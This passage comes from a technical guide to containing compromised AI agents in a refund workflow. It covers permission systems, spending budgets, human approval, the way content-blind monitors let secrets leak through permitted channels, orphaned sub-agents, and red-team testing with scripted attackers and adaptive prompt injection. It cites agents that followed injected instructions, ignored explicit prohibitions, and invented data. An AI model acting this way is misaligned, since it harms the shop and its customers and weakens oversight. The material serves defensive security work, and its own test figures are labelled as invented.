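PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth*, avoids the problem by never showing untrusted text to the model that derives the policy. The user signs the text of the task, and each service involved derives its own rule from that text. Suppose the task is to pay a quarter of the user's Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account if the balance is over $1,000. The process has four steps:

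1. Chase's model translates the task into a short program in a restricted language. The model receives only the task and descriptions of the tools.
2. Ordinary software works out from the program which transfer Chase should expect. The recipient must be the Citi account, the amount must be a quarter of the balance, and the balance must be over $1,000.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed record, which also states what the number represents.
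4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches Citi's record. Chase verifies the signature, calculates $1,200 ÷ 4 = $300, and makes the payment.

A request for $301, or for $300 to someone else, doesn't match the rule, so Chase asks the user about it. The agent can't invent a different balance because it can't forge Citi's signature. An ordinary token couldn't include this limit in advance because nobody knows the amount until Citi returns the balance.

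Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that the tasks didn't require. PAuth blocked all 634, which the researchers define as asking the user. It carried out 71 of the original tasks without asking. The other 29 left out details or referred to text elsewhere, such as a file of instructions. After the researchers rewrote the tasks to include the missing details, PAuth carried out all 100 without asking.

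Those clear tasks suit PAuth well, and its perfect score mainly shows that GPT-4.1 translated them correctly. Sharma and colleagues argue that a mistranslation would nearly always cause an unnecessary question, because a wrong rule is unlikely to match the attacker's account number by chance. Their argument is convincing for account numbers but less so for conditions. If the translation left out "if the balance is over $1,000", Chase would make a payment that the user hadn't authorised.

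The wrong calls in the test had altered arguments, used other tools or skipped conditions. The researchers don't list repeats of a valid payment among them, and they leave each service to prevent replay between sessions. A service that uses PAuth should therefore still require a single-use key. PAuth also assumes that the user reads each task carefully before signing it and that each service reports its own data truthfully. Every service involved must run a model and can read the whole task.

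#### The policy for the refund desk

Progent and PAuth both trust the person who sets the task. This is reasonable for a personal assistant, whose user is entitled to spend their own money. At the refund desk, however, the customer making the request may be the attacker. If software derived the policy from the customer's email, asking for $60 on order 88213 would be enough to authorise the refund.

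The shop therefore has to write the rules for refunds, which is feasible because there are so few actions. If it later gives its staff a general assistant, it could combine its own rules with policies derived from each task, as Progent allows. The shop's rules would take priority, so a derived policy couldn't permit anything they forbid.

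## Limiting and repairing damage done with valid permissions

A shop can check every refund against its own records and still lose money to a compromised agent. For example, an attacker who controls Reviewer could make it approve refunds for items that supposedly arrived broken. Each refund is for a real order, is no more than the customer paid, and has a genuine signature and token. The shop's records can't show whether the item was broken, so the refund service pays.

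In this example, the attacker makes Reviewer approve 400 refunds an hour at $95 each. Staff notice after 30 minutes and take another 5 to revoke Reviewer's access. In those 35 minutes, the refund service pays 400 × 35/60 ≈ 233 refunds, which costs the shop 233 × $95 = $22,135. The shop loses the full amount even though the attacker profits only from refunds to customer accounts they control.

### Limits on totals

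The refund service could refuse any refund that would take the day's total above $2,000. The attack would then stop after 21 refunds and $1,995, even if nobody had noticed it. In general, the loss *L* has this upper bound:

*L* ≤ min(*B*, *r* × *v* × *T*)

*B* is the money left in the budget, *r* is the number of harmful actions per hour, *v* is the largest value of one action, and *T* is the time in hours from the first harmful action until the attacker's permissions stop working. Here the bound is $2,000, the smaller of $2,000 and 400 × $95 × 35/60 ≈ $22,167. A designer should set *v* to the highest value the system allows. Reviewer may approve up to $200, so without a budget the same attack could cost 233 × $200 = $46,600.

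The service has to update the total in the same transaction as the refund:

```sql
UPDATE refund_budget
SET spent = spent + 95
WHERE day = current_date AND spent + 95 <= 2000;
```

If this statement changes no row, the service refuses the refund. When two requests arrive together, PostgreSQL by default makes the second wait and then rechecks the condition against the new total. No agent should have permission to change this table.

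Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions ("aggregation bounds") as one of two main unresolved gaps in agent authorization. They are mostly concerned with combined information, since an assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, email and contacts can work out facts it couldn't learn from any one of them. Total spending is much easier to limit because software can add up the amounts.

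With a budget for each calendar day, the attacker can take $1,995 just before midnight and another $1,995 just after. A rolling 24-hour limit prevents this, but the service then has to add up recent refunds under a lock.

Limits also block refunds to honest customers at busy times. Suppose the shop normally pays 25 refunds a day averaging $50, or $1,250 in total. After a holiday sale it might owe $3,000 in one day, and a $2,000 daily limit would delay the last $1,000. An attacker could cause the same delay by using up the limit. The service can hold the excess refunds for staff to review instead of refusing them, and staff can raise the limit before a sale. Separate limits for each refund reason also help, because an attacker who claims broken items can't use up the money for parcels that the delivery company has confirmed as lost.

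An attacker who steals slowly is harder to stop. On an ordinary day, $750 of the budget is left over, and an attacker who took that much every day would have $22,500 after 30 days, slightly more than from the half-hour burst. To catch this, the shop has to look for slower changes, such as a week-to-week rise in broken-item claims.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain co-wrote, also recommends rate limits to disrupt malicious workflows. A limit of 10 refunds in any hour would reduce the loss in the example to $950. But it would allow 240 refunds a day, worth $22,800, so the shop needs the budget as well.

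### Delayed and reversible writes

The shop can also wait before it sends the money. The refund service records each refund as pending, and a separate payment program pays it after a holding time *H*. If staff cancel all pending refunds when they stop the attack, the bound becomes:

*L* ≤ min(*B*, *r* × *v* × max(0, *T* − *H*))

If the hold lasts one hour and the attack is stopped in 35 minutes, the shop pays nothing. Railway's 48-hour wait before erasing a deleted volume works the same way.

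A delay only helps if somebody notices the attack before the delay ends. An attacker who starts on Friday evening can wait out a one-hour hold if nobody checks until Monday. Customers don't complain about unexpected refunds, so the shop can't rely on them to report the problem. A longer hold gives staff more time but makes honest customers wait longer for their refunds, although an hour matters little when a card refund already takes days.

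Some writes can be reversed after they take effect. If the shop keeps the old value each time it changes a customer's address, staff can put it back. But once a payment has reached a customer's bank, the shop depends on the customer or the payment provider to return it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Gradient Institute for Australia's AI Safety Institute, recommends checkpoints in long tasks so that operators can return agents to an earlier state. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo what the agents have already done outside the system.

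### Human approval of the exact action

A person can approve each irreversible action before the shop's agents take it. The approval should cover the exact action and arguments. If an employee approves only "a refund for this customer", a compromised agent can still choose the order and the amount.

The approval could work as follows:

1. The refund service receives the call and builds the approval screen from the call's own arguments, without using the agent's summary.
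2. The member of staff approves, and the approval program signs a hash of the action, order, amount, payout account, task, expiry time and a single-use number.
3. Before it pays, the refund service computes the same hash from the call it is about to run, and compares the two.

The service then refuses both a changed amount and a second payment under the same approval.

A prompt like "Allow this action?" gives the approver too little information to judge the request. Surapani and colleagues recommend a screen that shows the operation, its arguments and the sources that influenced it, with options to approve once, narrow the request, edit it or refuse. For a broken-item claim, the screen might show that the only evidence is one email without a photograph. The screen should clearly label any text from the customer or the agents, because an attacker can write text to persuade the approver too.

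The Australian Signals Directorate advises that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A threshold on individual refunds is easy to avoid. If the shop requires approval only for refunds above $100, the attacker's $95 refunds go through without review. The shop could also require approval for any refund that would take the day's total above $1,000. In the example, the first ten refunds would go through and the eleventh would need approval.

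Too many requests make approval worthless. At 400 refunds an hour, one arrives every nine seconds. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers under such a load trust the system too much, tire of repeated decisions and start to approve by reflex. This can go unnoticed for a long time, until there is a visible failure.

They recommend a maximum load for each reviewer. Operators can track how long reviewers spend on each request, how often they refuse, and how many planted errors they catch. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. If each refund takes two minutes to review, one person can handle 30 an hour. Even if that person approved everything, the shop would lose at most $2,850 an hour instead of $38,000.

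Approval by a second model is a weaker safeguard than approval by a person. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests having several agents approve moderate-risk actions and adding a person for high-risk ones. But Reid and colleagues cite a test of over 350 language models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Two models that read the same false email are therefore likely to make the same mistake.

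The directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A desk that pays out money would need tight limits to count as low-risk.

### DelegateGuard

Budgets work for refunds because each refund costs a known amount, but a single message can reveal an entire secret. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tested how far permissions can prevent such leaks when agents delegate work to each other.

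Their system, a Python program outside the model, checks every action that moves data. It gives each agent a grant with seven parts:

*G* = ⟨*h*, *p*, *L*, *O*, *S*, *d*, *r*⟩

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *h* | the agent that holds the grant |
| *p* | the purpose, such as "summarise this contract" |
| *L* | the labels of the data the agent may handle |
| *O* | the operations it may perform |
| *S* | the destinations to which it may send data |
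| *d* | how many more levels of delegation the grant allows |
| *r* | whether someone has revoked the grant |

DelegateGuard allows an action only if the agent holds a grant that covers the purpose, labels, operation and destination, and nobody has revoked that grant or any grant it came from. An agent that passes on a grant can narrow it but not widen it, and each hand-over lowers *d*.

In DelegateGuard, revoking a grant also revokes every grant derived from it, which token exchange doesn't do by default. This matters when agents take work from a queue, because an agent may start on a task after somebody has cancelled the larger job. The drawback is that DelegateGuard must store the whole tree of grants and check it before every action. The prototype also has no expiry times, though Tran-Truong and colleagues say a real deployment could add them.

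#### What the tests found

The benchmark has five workflows: email, calendars, contract summaries, code review and customer records. The attacker's instructions arrive in a tool's output, in shared memory or in another agent's message. They tell the agent to send data outside, to create a grant with extra permissions, or to act after its grant has been revoked. This gives 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 attacks, each with a benign counterpart.

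DelegateGuard blocked all 45 prepared violations and allowed all 45 honest actions. The researchers treat this result only as a check that the program follows its rules, because each violation was designed to break one of those rules.

Two small open models then chose the actions. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and DelegateGuard blocked all of these proposals. Both models are old, and a current flagship model would probably propose the attacker's action far less often, but DelegateGuard's decisions don't depend on which model is running.

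In a longer test, agents running Qwen2.5-7B exchanged messages over several turns. After a refusal, they saw the reason and could try once more. The 90 runs, half of them attacked, produced 102 unsafe proposals. Without protection, data leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked runs (84%). With DelegateGuard, it leaked in 9 of 45 (20%), and the agents completed all 45 honest tasks.

All nine remaining leaks occurred in code review. The test combined five workflows with three arrangements of agents and three attack routes, so each workflow had nine attacked runs. DelegateGuard therefore stopped every leak in the other four workflows and none in code review. The code-review agent handles details of an undisclosed security flaw, and its job is to post a comment that outsiders can read, so the attacker only had to make it include those details in the comment.

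Another experiment used scripted agents to compare DelegateGuard with other defences:

| Defence | Leak rate | Honest tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 100% |
| List of permitted destinations | 0.20 | 100% |
| Rules on which labelled data may go where | 0.20 | 100% |
| Filter that blocks any message containing the secret | 0.00 | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 0.20 | 100% |

A plain list of permitted destinations reduced leaks as much as DelegateGuard did, so the main result doesn't show the benefit of DelegateGuard's more complex design. The benefit appears in ten further cases, all of which the list allowed and DelegateGuard blocked. In five, an agent tried to act after someone had cancelled its task, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination.

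DelegateGuard also depends on the first grant being right. When the researchers added one outside web address to that grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. DelegateGuard still blocked the other 15, which relied on revoked grants.

#### Proposition 1

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that the code-review leak comes from the kind of monitor they use, not from a mistake in their program. The monitor decides from the holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and history of the grant, but ignores a message's content and length. Their Proposition 1 states that any such monitor will let an agent send a secret to any permitted destination that outsiders can read.

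The proof compares two messages:

1. Take an honest message that the monitor allows to a visible destination.
2. Replace its contents with the secret and leave everything else unchanged.
3. The monitor sees the same holder, purpose, labels, operation and destination, so it makes the same decision.
4. The secret reaches the destination, where outsiders can read it.

The second step assumes the labels stay the same. They do if the agent needs the secret for its job, as in code review, or if it supplies the labels itself and can leave one out. If trusted software attached the labels, the monitor could still block a secret the agent had no permission to handle.

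The result is close to obvious, since a monitor can't react to something it doesn't examine, but it shows a designer what to add. In three further workflows with visible destinations, 36 of 84 attacks leaked data. When the researchers treated every permitted destination as internal, none leaked data.

Limits on quantity help less against leaks than against improper refunds, because a home address fits in a single line. No agent at the refund desk can currently write to customers. If the shop let Intake answer emails, a compromised Intake could leak secrets to an outsider in a permitted reply. To avoid free text, the shop could have Intake choose one of four standard replies, which ordinary software would complete from the customer's own order. Intake could then reveal at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of secret information through the wording of each reply, but some customers would get an answer that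 doesn't quite fit their question.

### Orphaned agents and changed permissions

An agent can start other agents, which may keep running after it stops. Reid and colleagues call those left running orphaned instances. Suppose Reviewer started a helper agent for each customer photograph. If staff shut down only Reviewer, the helpers could keep reading files and sending messages with nobody responsible for them.

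Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which an agent that stops also tells its sub-agents to stop. That works for an honest agent, but a compromised Reviewer might never send the signal. The software that runs the agents should therefore keep its own record of which agent started which, and stop them all itself.

Time limits also end orphaned agents without Reviewer's help, though a limit that is too short will interrupt legitimate work. Caps on the number of sub-agents and their calls limit the damage they can do before the time limit expires. Revoking a whole tree of grants, as DelegateGuard does, stops the sub-agents from using their permissions but leaves their processes running.

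Permissions can also change while a task is running. Suppose Reviewer approves a $150 refund at 14:05, and the shop lowers Reviewer's maximum from $200 to $50 at 14:10. If the refund service checks only the token, it will still pay the $150. Reid and colleagues say that such changes must interrupt agents mid-task, because a check at the start isn't enough. The refund service should look up Reviewer's current maximum just before each payment and send any approval above it to staff.

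In a hypothetical example from the Australian Signals Directorate, a customer support agent keeps using permission decisions it stored at start-up. An attacker who compromises a scheduling tool uses those old decisions to reach account functions and then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

### The order of response

Official guidance on incidents involving agents is new and covers this case only partly. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) groups ten voluntary practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The US agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Their definition of an incident excludes actions that an adversary directed, so it wouldn't cover a hijacked Reviewer.

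*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticises this exclusion. It adds that the monitoring in the guidance leaves out identities and tokens, which a deployed agent uses to act.

Many of the agencies' practical steps still apply to a compromised agent. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports that they recommend stopping the agent automatically, disabling credentials it could have used, rebuilding affected systems from verified versions and searching for anything it left behind. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's guidance does cover prompt injection and unsafe tool use.

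The US agencies give no stage priority over the others, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. The Australian Signals Directorate asks for tested response procedures but doesn't set out a sequence. For a system with delegated tokens, the following order makes sense:

1. Stop new grants. The token service refuses every request from Reviewer and every exchange of Reviewer's approvals. If staff revoked tokens first, Reviewer could replace them at a rate of 400 an hour.
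2. Revoke existing grants. The refund service refuses any token that names Reviewer as the approver. Even without this step, the last refund token would expire five minutes after the token service stopped issuing them.
3. Rotate keys. Staff disable Reviewer's signing key, certificate and database password at once. They issue new ones only to a rebuilt Reviewer, because malicious code in the old process could read those too.
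4. Halt delegated agents that are still running. Staff stop Reviewer and its helpers, cancel pending refunds and withdraw Reviewer's messages from the queue.
5. Trace every write back to the task that caused it.
6. Restore the affected data.

If a single switch carries out the first four steps, the operator should use it. Shutting down Reviewer's process alone isn't enough, because staff often won't know at first whether the attacker also has Reviewer's keys.

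Surapani and colleagues distinguish a suspended agent from a retired one, so that operators can cut off an agent without losing its records. The shop should also keep Reviewer's old public key and record when it stopped being valid, because investigators will need the key to check earlier messages.

The attack may not have begun with Reviewer. If a false report from Intake misled Reviewer, the rebuilt version will read the same report and approve the same refunds. Before restarting Reviewer, staff should set aside everything it had read since the first suspicious approval.

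A false alarm does little harm at this desk. The desk handles 25 refunds on an ordinary day, so stopping the agents for an hour delays about one customer. The shop can therefore let any staff member on duty stop them without asking a manager.

### Audit trails

A log that records only the acting agent won't help much when the agent has valid permissions. In another hypothetical from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker uses a procurement agent's excessive permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The log entries look legitimate because they name a trusted agent, which delays detection.

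For each refund, the log should therefore also show what led to it:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | 5001 |
| Refund token | rt-5521 |
| Approved by | reviewer-3, one particular running copy of Reviewer |
| Messages Reviewer had read | the identifiers of Intake's and Research's reports |
| Original source | the identifier of the customer's email |
| Action | refund $60 on order 88213 |
| Time | when the service paid |

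Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy of an agent its own identity, so that investigators can tell identical copies apart. They also explain why tracing can fail even with a good log. The decisive step may be hard to identify, or there may not be one, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. The burst of $95 refunds is close to that case, since no single refund looks wrong.

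Staff can start by listing all refunds that reviewer-3 approved after 14:00, when the attack began, and grouping them by original source. If all 233 trace back to one email, the next step is to find every other task that used it, because a false statement can spread well beyond the writes it caused directly.

Reid and colleagues describe an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a digital workspace. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A record of which agent had created the file, and from what source, would have made the mistake easier to find.

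The refund service and the database should write the log, and no agent should be able to change it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends holding any request to delete log entries until a person has reviewed it. TechRadar says investigators should treat an agent's account of events as a claim and rely on records from the systems it acted on.

The shop also has to keep its logs long enough to investigate incidents that come to light months later. According to TechRadar, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days could not have investigated either incident. Longer storage costs more and keeps customers' data for longer, so the logs should contain identifiers instead of full emails where possible.

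### Restoring the database

PostgreSQL can restore a database to a chosen moment, which is called point-in-time recovery. It writes every change to a write-ahead log before it updates the tables. If the shop keeps a full backup and all later log files, it can load the backup on another server and replay the changes until just before the attack:

```
restore_command = 'cp /archive/%f %p'
recovery_target_time = '2026-10-05 13:59:00+00'
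recovery_target_action = 'pause'
```

The first line fetches the stored log files, the second sets the stopping time, and the third lets staff inspect the result before anyone uses it. The backup must have finished before that stopping time, and PostgreSQL can't replay anything after a missing log file. The procedure restores everything on the database server, so staff can't use it to recover a single table in place.

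Replacing the live database with this copy after the refund attack would be a mistake. It would erase every honest order since 13:59. It would also delete the records of the 233 false refunds, although the money has already gone, so the refund service would find no earlier refund on those orders and might pay them again. Tasks that Records finished after 13:59 would reopen, and the database would lose its record of which messages and tokens it had already accepted.

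Staff should instead leave the copy on its separate server and use it to repair individual rows. Before they copy back an old value, they should check that the current value is still the one the attack wrote. Otherwise they could overwrite a later, legitimate change.

| Damage | Repair | What may remain lost |
|---|---|---|
| False refund, not yet paid | cancel it | nothing |
| False refund, already paid | mark it as fraudulent, keep the row, and ask for the money back | money that nobody returns |
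| Task wrongly marked "done" | reopen it after checking that the shop hasn't paid | the customer's time |
| False text in the queue | set it aside and review decisions that relied on it | decisions that staff can't trace |
| Order details sent to an outsider | tell the customers affected | the secrecy of the details |

Restoring the whole database is the better choice when an attack has deleted entire tables. Before restarting the agents, staff then need to import refunds from the payment provider's records and close tasks the desk has already completed.

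According to Инк, the US agencies advise organisations to test their recovery procedures in advance, and to document each decision to resume operations and the risk they accepted. A practice restoration will reveal a missing log file while the organisation can still make a new backup. The backups also need credentials that no agent can read, because an attacker who can delete the backups can make the damage permanent.

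## Testing containment with a deliberately compromised agent

A practice restoration shows whether the shop could repair its database after an attack. The shop can also test how far an attack would get by taking over one of its own agents in a copy of the system and trying to do damage.

Testers should assume that the attacker already controls an agent, and replace that agent with a script. If the test starts with a hostile email instead, and Intake's model ignores it, the tester learns about the model but not about the permissions, tokens and checks behind it. Safin and colleagues avoided this problem by scripting their compromised reviewer.

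### The procedure

1. Build a sandboxed copy with the live system's roles, grants, policies and services. Give it invented customers, its own keys, a dummy payment program and no network route to the live system.
2. Write the unsafe and honest test cases, and fix them before the first run.
3. Replace one agent with the script. Run the script as an output attacker and then as a key attacker, and repeat this for each agent. Run the channel attacker separately, because it controls no agent.
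4. From each position, try every class of database action, both directly and through each peer.
5. After each trial, record what changed in the database, then restore the copy.
6. Repeat the trials with defences removed, and run the honest cases in each configuration.

As an output attacker, the script can only return text and tool calls, which the agent's normal software then handles. As a key attacker, it runs on another machine with the agent's database password, certificate and signing key. The channel attacker gets a login that can read and change any row in agent_tasks.

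The seven classes of database action are the ones listed earlier, from inserting a false record to leaving misleading text. Combining them with four agents, two kinds of attacker and four routes (direct or through one of three peers) gives 4 × 2 × 4 × 7 = 224 cases. The channel attacker adds 4 × 7 = 28 more, because it can alter messages to any of the four agents. Most cases need only a few lines of script.

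*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) is a useful model for the list of cases. It uses 313: 54 normal operations, 74 openly dangerous ones, 122 attempts to evade the rules, 31 forged, replayed or altered approvals, and 32 broken preconditions, such as a missing policy file. The last group tests whether the system refuses when part of it fails. The researchers fixed the list before testing any versions of the system and did not adjust it to suit any of them.

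Replacing one agent at a time can't test a rule that requires two approvals. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the "authority cut" as the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to produce a valid approval for a false claim. At the refund desk, that number is one. If the shop required two signatures, the tester would have to compromise two agents at a time.

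The remaining agents should take part in two sets of runs. In the first, simple stubs replace their models and follow every instruction they receive, which matches the worst case assumed in the reach calculation. In the second, the agents use their real models, which shows what an attacker could probably achieve today.

Models can differ widely in how often they attempt a forbidden action. Zhu and colleagues gave four models approvals with invalid proofs, while ordinary software checked the proofs before any action took effect. Llama 4 Maverick requested the forbidden action in 54.2% of trials, Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1%, GPT-5.4 in 0.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. The software blocked every such request. A trial with Claude alone would also have ended with no forbidden actions taking effect, but it would not have tested whether the software could block them.

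### Judging by the database

The tester should compare the tables, their structure and the list of permissions before and after each trial, because an agent's report that it refused an action is not evidence that the action didn't happen.

Comparing only the start and end states would miss a payout account that the attacker changed and then changed back. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of people and agents working together, counts a run as unsafe if an agent takes any unsafe action, even if somebody later corrects the result. At the refund desk, a database trigger on each table can copy every change to a log that no agent can alter.

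Reading data doesn't change it. To detect copied secrets, the tester can put a unique invented phone number in the customers table, then search for it in the queue, the agents' messages and outgoing email.

Trials that end in errors should be counted separately. If the script crashes before it sends anything, the database stays unchanged and the trial looks like a successful defence. *ToolFence* (2026), which also judges outcomes by the state of the test environment, counts execution errors as failures to do useful work but never as successful attacks. This avoids inflating the number of successful attacks, but a high error rate can still make a defence look better than it is.

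### Removing one defence at a time

Suppose the tester prepares 48 refund requests that the shop shouldn't pay. The shop's records contradict 36 of them, for example because the parcel arrived or the customer was already refunded. The other 12 falsely claim that an item was broken, and no record can disprove them.

In one attack, the scripted Intake tells Records that Reviewer has approved each refund. In the other, a scripted Reviewer approves the refunds itself with its real signing key. Stubs replace the other models, and each trial starts with an unused daily budget. The results in this table and all later test results for the refund desk are invented.

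| Defences removed | Paid when Intake invents approvals | Paid when Reviewer approves falsely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 48 | 12 of 48 |
| Message checks | 0 | 12 |
| Refund tokens | 0 | 12 |
| Checks against the shop's records | 0 | 48 |
| Message checks and refund tokens | 12 | 12 |
| All three | 48 | 48 |

The checks against the shop's records do all the containing when Reviewer is compromised, since Reviewer can obtain genuine tokens and signatures.

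In the Intake column, the message checks and the tokens each stop the attack on their own, so the shop stays safe until it loses both. This column is easier to misread, because removing any single defence changes nothing, which might suggest that the shop needs none of them. Testing each defence alone, as well as removing each one in turn, would show that either of these two is enough. With ten defences, that takes 20 configurations, compared with 1,024 for every possible combination.

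### Honest tasks

Surapani and colleagues want tests of least privilege to report wrongful refusals, the burden on users and delay, as well as attacks prevented. If tests counted only attacks prevented, a refund service that refused every request would get a perfect score. They add that the field has no agreed criteria for this yet.

Defences that restrict an agent's actions can also block legitimate work. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 600 office tasks, with no attacker, in which the user allowed some actions and reserved others. For example, an agent might have to draft a referral letter while also having access to the tool that would fax it. One defence, which passed steadily narrower permissions from agent to agent, blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the tasks required and reduced the share of completed tasks by up to 36.3 percentage points. Another defence, which compared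 each call with the user's original request, reduced that share by only 1.6 points overall.

Refund tokens also narrow in scope at each hand-over, so the problem in the first result could affect them too. The risk should be lower here because the shop's chain has only two hand-overs and ordinary software sets the limits. But only honest test cases can show how much legitimate work the tokens block.

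The tester also needs runs without an adversary. In *MasDrift*, uncompromised agents took a reserved action in 2.7% of tasks under a single supervisor and in 19.8% of tasks in a three-level hierarchy. A tester who ran only trials with an attack might blame the attacker for mistakes the agents would have made anyway.

### What to record

The unsafe action rate and the judgment bypass rate should be read together:

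| Unsafe action rate | Judgment bypass rate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | the review failed, but later checks contained the attack |
| Low | Low | the reviewer refused, so later checks had little to do |
| High | High | neither the review nor the later checks worked |
| High | Low | the system carried out actions that the reviewer had refused |

The tester then runs the same 48 refunds with all defences on and real models in the other agents. This time Intake uses its best remaining attack, sending false reports to Reviewer. The tester also runs 100 legitimate refunds with no adversary.

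| Measure (invented results) | Intake as output attacker | Reviewer as key attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action rate | 9 of 48 (18.8%) | 12 of 48 (25.0%) |
| Judgment bypass rate | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 48 of 48 (100%) |
| Reach besides refunds, measured and calculated | 3 of 4 pairs | 4 of 4 pairs |
| Time from stop order to last false refund | 11 minutes | 20 seconds |

| Honest refunds (invented results) | Defences on | Defences off |
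|---|---|---|
| Completed | 94 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Median time | 44 seconds | 41 seconds |

Intake deceived Reviewer 31 times, and the checks against the shop's records stopped 22 of those refunds. The nine they didn't stop were for supposedly broken items. Reviewer's 100% was guaranteed because the script replaced the review.

Measured reach is the set of operations the script caused. Intake's measured reach was one pair smaller than its calculated reach because Research's model didn't send Intake the order details. The shop should still plan for all four pairs, since a different message might get Research to send them. A measured reach larger than the calculated one would be more serious, because it would mean a path was missing from the inventory.

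The 11 minutes would be the most useful finding. Staff stopped Intake at once but forgot to withdraw its false reports from the queue, so Reviewer kept acting on them. These times exclude the time needed to detect the attack. If staff need 30 minutes to notice it, *T* in the loss formula is 41 minutes for Intake.

The test should time containment until the last accepted write, even if staff told the agents to stop earlier, because agents may not obey. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of revocation in agents' memory, found that in 12.9% of trials, agents chose an action their prompt explicitly prohibited. Most of these cases came from a single scenario about deleting backups, and the rate in the other four scenarios was 4.6%.

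Six legitimate refunds failed with the defences on, and one failed with them off. The tester should look up the reason for each failure, because a wrong delivery record and an expired token can both cause a wrongful refusal but need different repairs.

### What zero failures proves

Suppose no attack succeeds in *n* trials. If each attack has a probability *p* of success and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

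(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 48 | 6.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) gives a quick approximation, the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of trials. For 300 trials, the result is also 1%.

The bound is the highest success rate that the test can't rule out at this confidence level, not an estimate of the true rate. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who made 400 attempts an hour would still succeed in about four of them.

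*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the same bound to judge a single control. It divides the upper bound on the attack success rate with the control on by the lower bound with it off. If all 48 attacks succeed without the control and none succeed with it, the lower bound is 93.9% and the upper bound is 6.1%. The ratio is about 0.06, so the control cuts successful attacks by at least about 94%, provided the trials are independent.

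Repeated runs of the same task usually aren't independent. Safin and colleagues ran 24 unsafe tasks three times each. If all 72 trials were independent, seeing no failures would give a 95% upper bound of 4.1% on the failure rate. But the unsafe action rate and the judgment bypass rate were identical across all three runs of each main condition, so the repeats added little information. The bound for 24 trials, 11.7%, is safer, but it still assumes that the tasks don't share a weakness.

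For the same reason, Zhu and colleagues calculated their uncertainty from the number of tasks, not the number of model calls. One of their experiments had 12,480 calls but only 120 tasks. The problem is most obvious with ordinary software. If the refund service rejects a call once, it will reject the identical call under the same conditions, so repeating the test 300 times teaches the tester nothing new.

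*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any limit on the number of trials, there is a rate of harm below which a clean result isn't informative. To bring the upper bound on the rate of harm down to one in a million, for example, a tester would need about three million clean, independent trials.

With ordinary software, testers can sometimes check every case instead of sampling. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes a tool that explores everything a simplified model of a defence can do within a set number of steps. The tool can find a sequence that nobody thought to test, but it can't show that the real program matches the simplified model.

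### Attackers who adapt

The bound also assumes that future attacks come from the same mix as the test cases. The scripted Reviewer succeeded in 25% of trials only because a quarter of the prepared refunds were for broken items. A real attacker would soon notice which claims worked and make only those, succeeding every time until the daily budget ran out. The tester should also record the most money an attacker can take in a day, which here is $2,000.

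*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much adaptation matters for prompt injection. It tests ten defences with five main models on tasks such as banking, travel and shopping, first using a fixed attack text from an existing benchmark. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then improves the attack over six rounds. In each round, it reviews the best attempts so far, guesses what kind of defence is in place, and writes a new text. Its only feedback is how often each attempt succeeded.

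These are the success rates against an agent running GPT-4o mini, which is now outdated:

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | filters text that looks like an injection | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | removes injected text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | filters text that looks like an injection | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | restricts tool calls, partly with a model's judgment | 2.6% | 6.4% |

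A tester who used only the fixed text would have rated PIGuard perfect. PIGuard also reduced the agents' ability to complete ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half.

Defences that restrict actions were more effective. Against Progent, DRIFT and a third system, ROPE, the adaptive attack succeeded at most 11% of the time on every type of task. The filters did worst when the user left the choice of action to a document. In those tasks, PIGuard let through 54.2% of adaptive attacks, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything. Refund requests fall between these two cases, because the action is known but the details come from an email.

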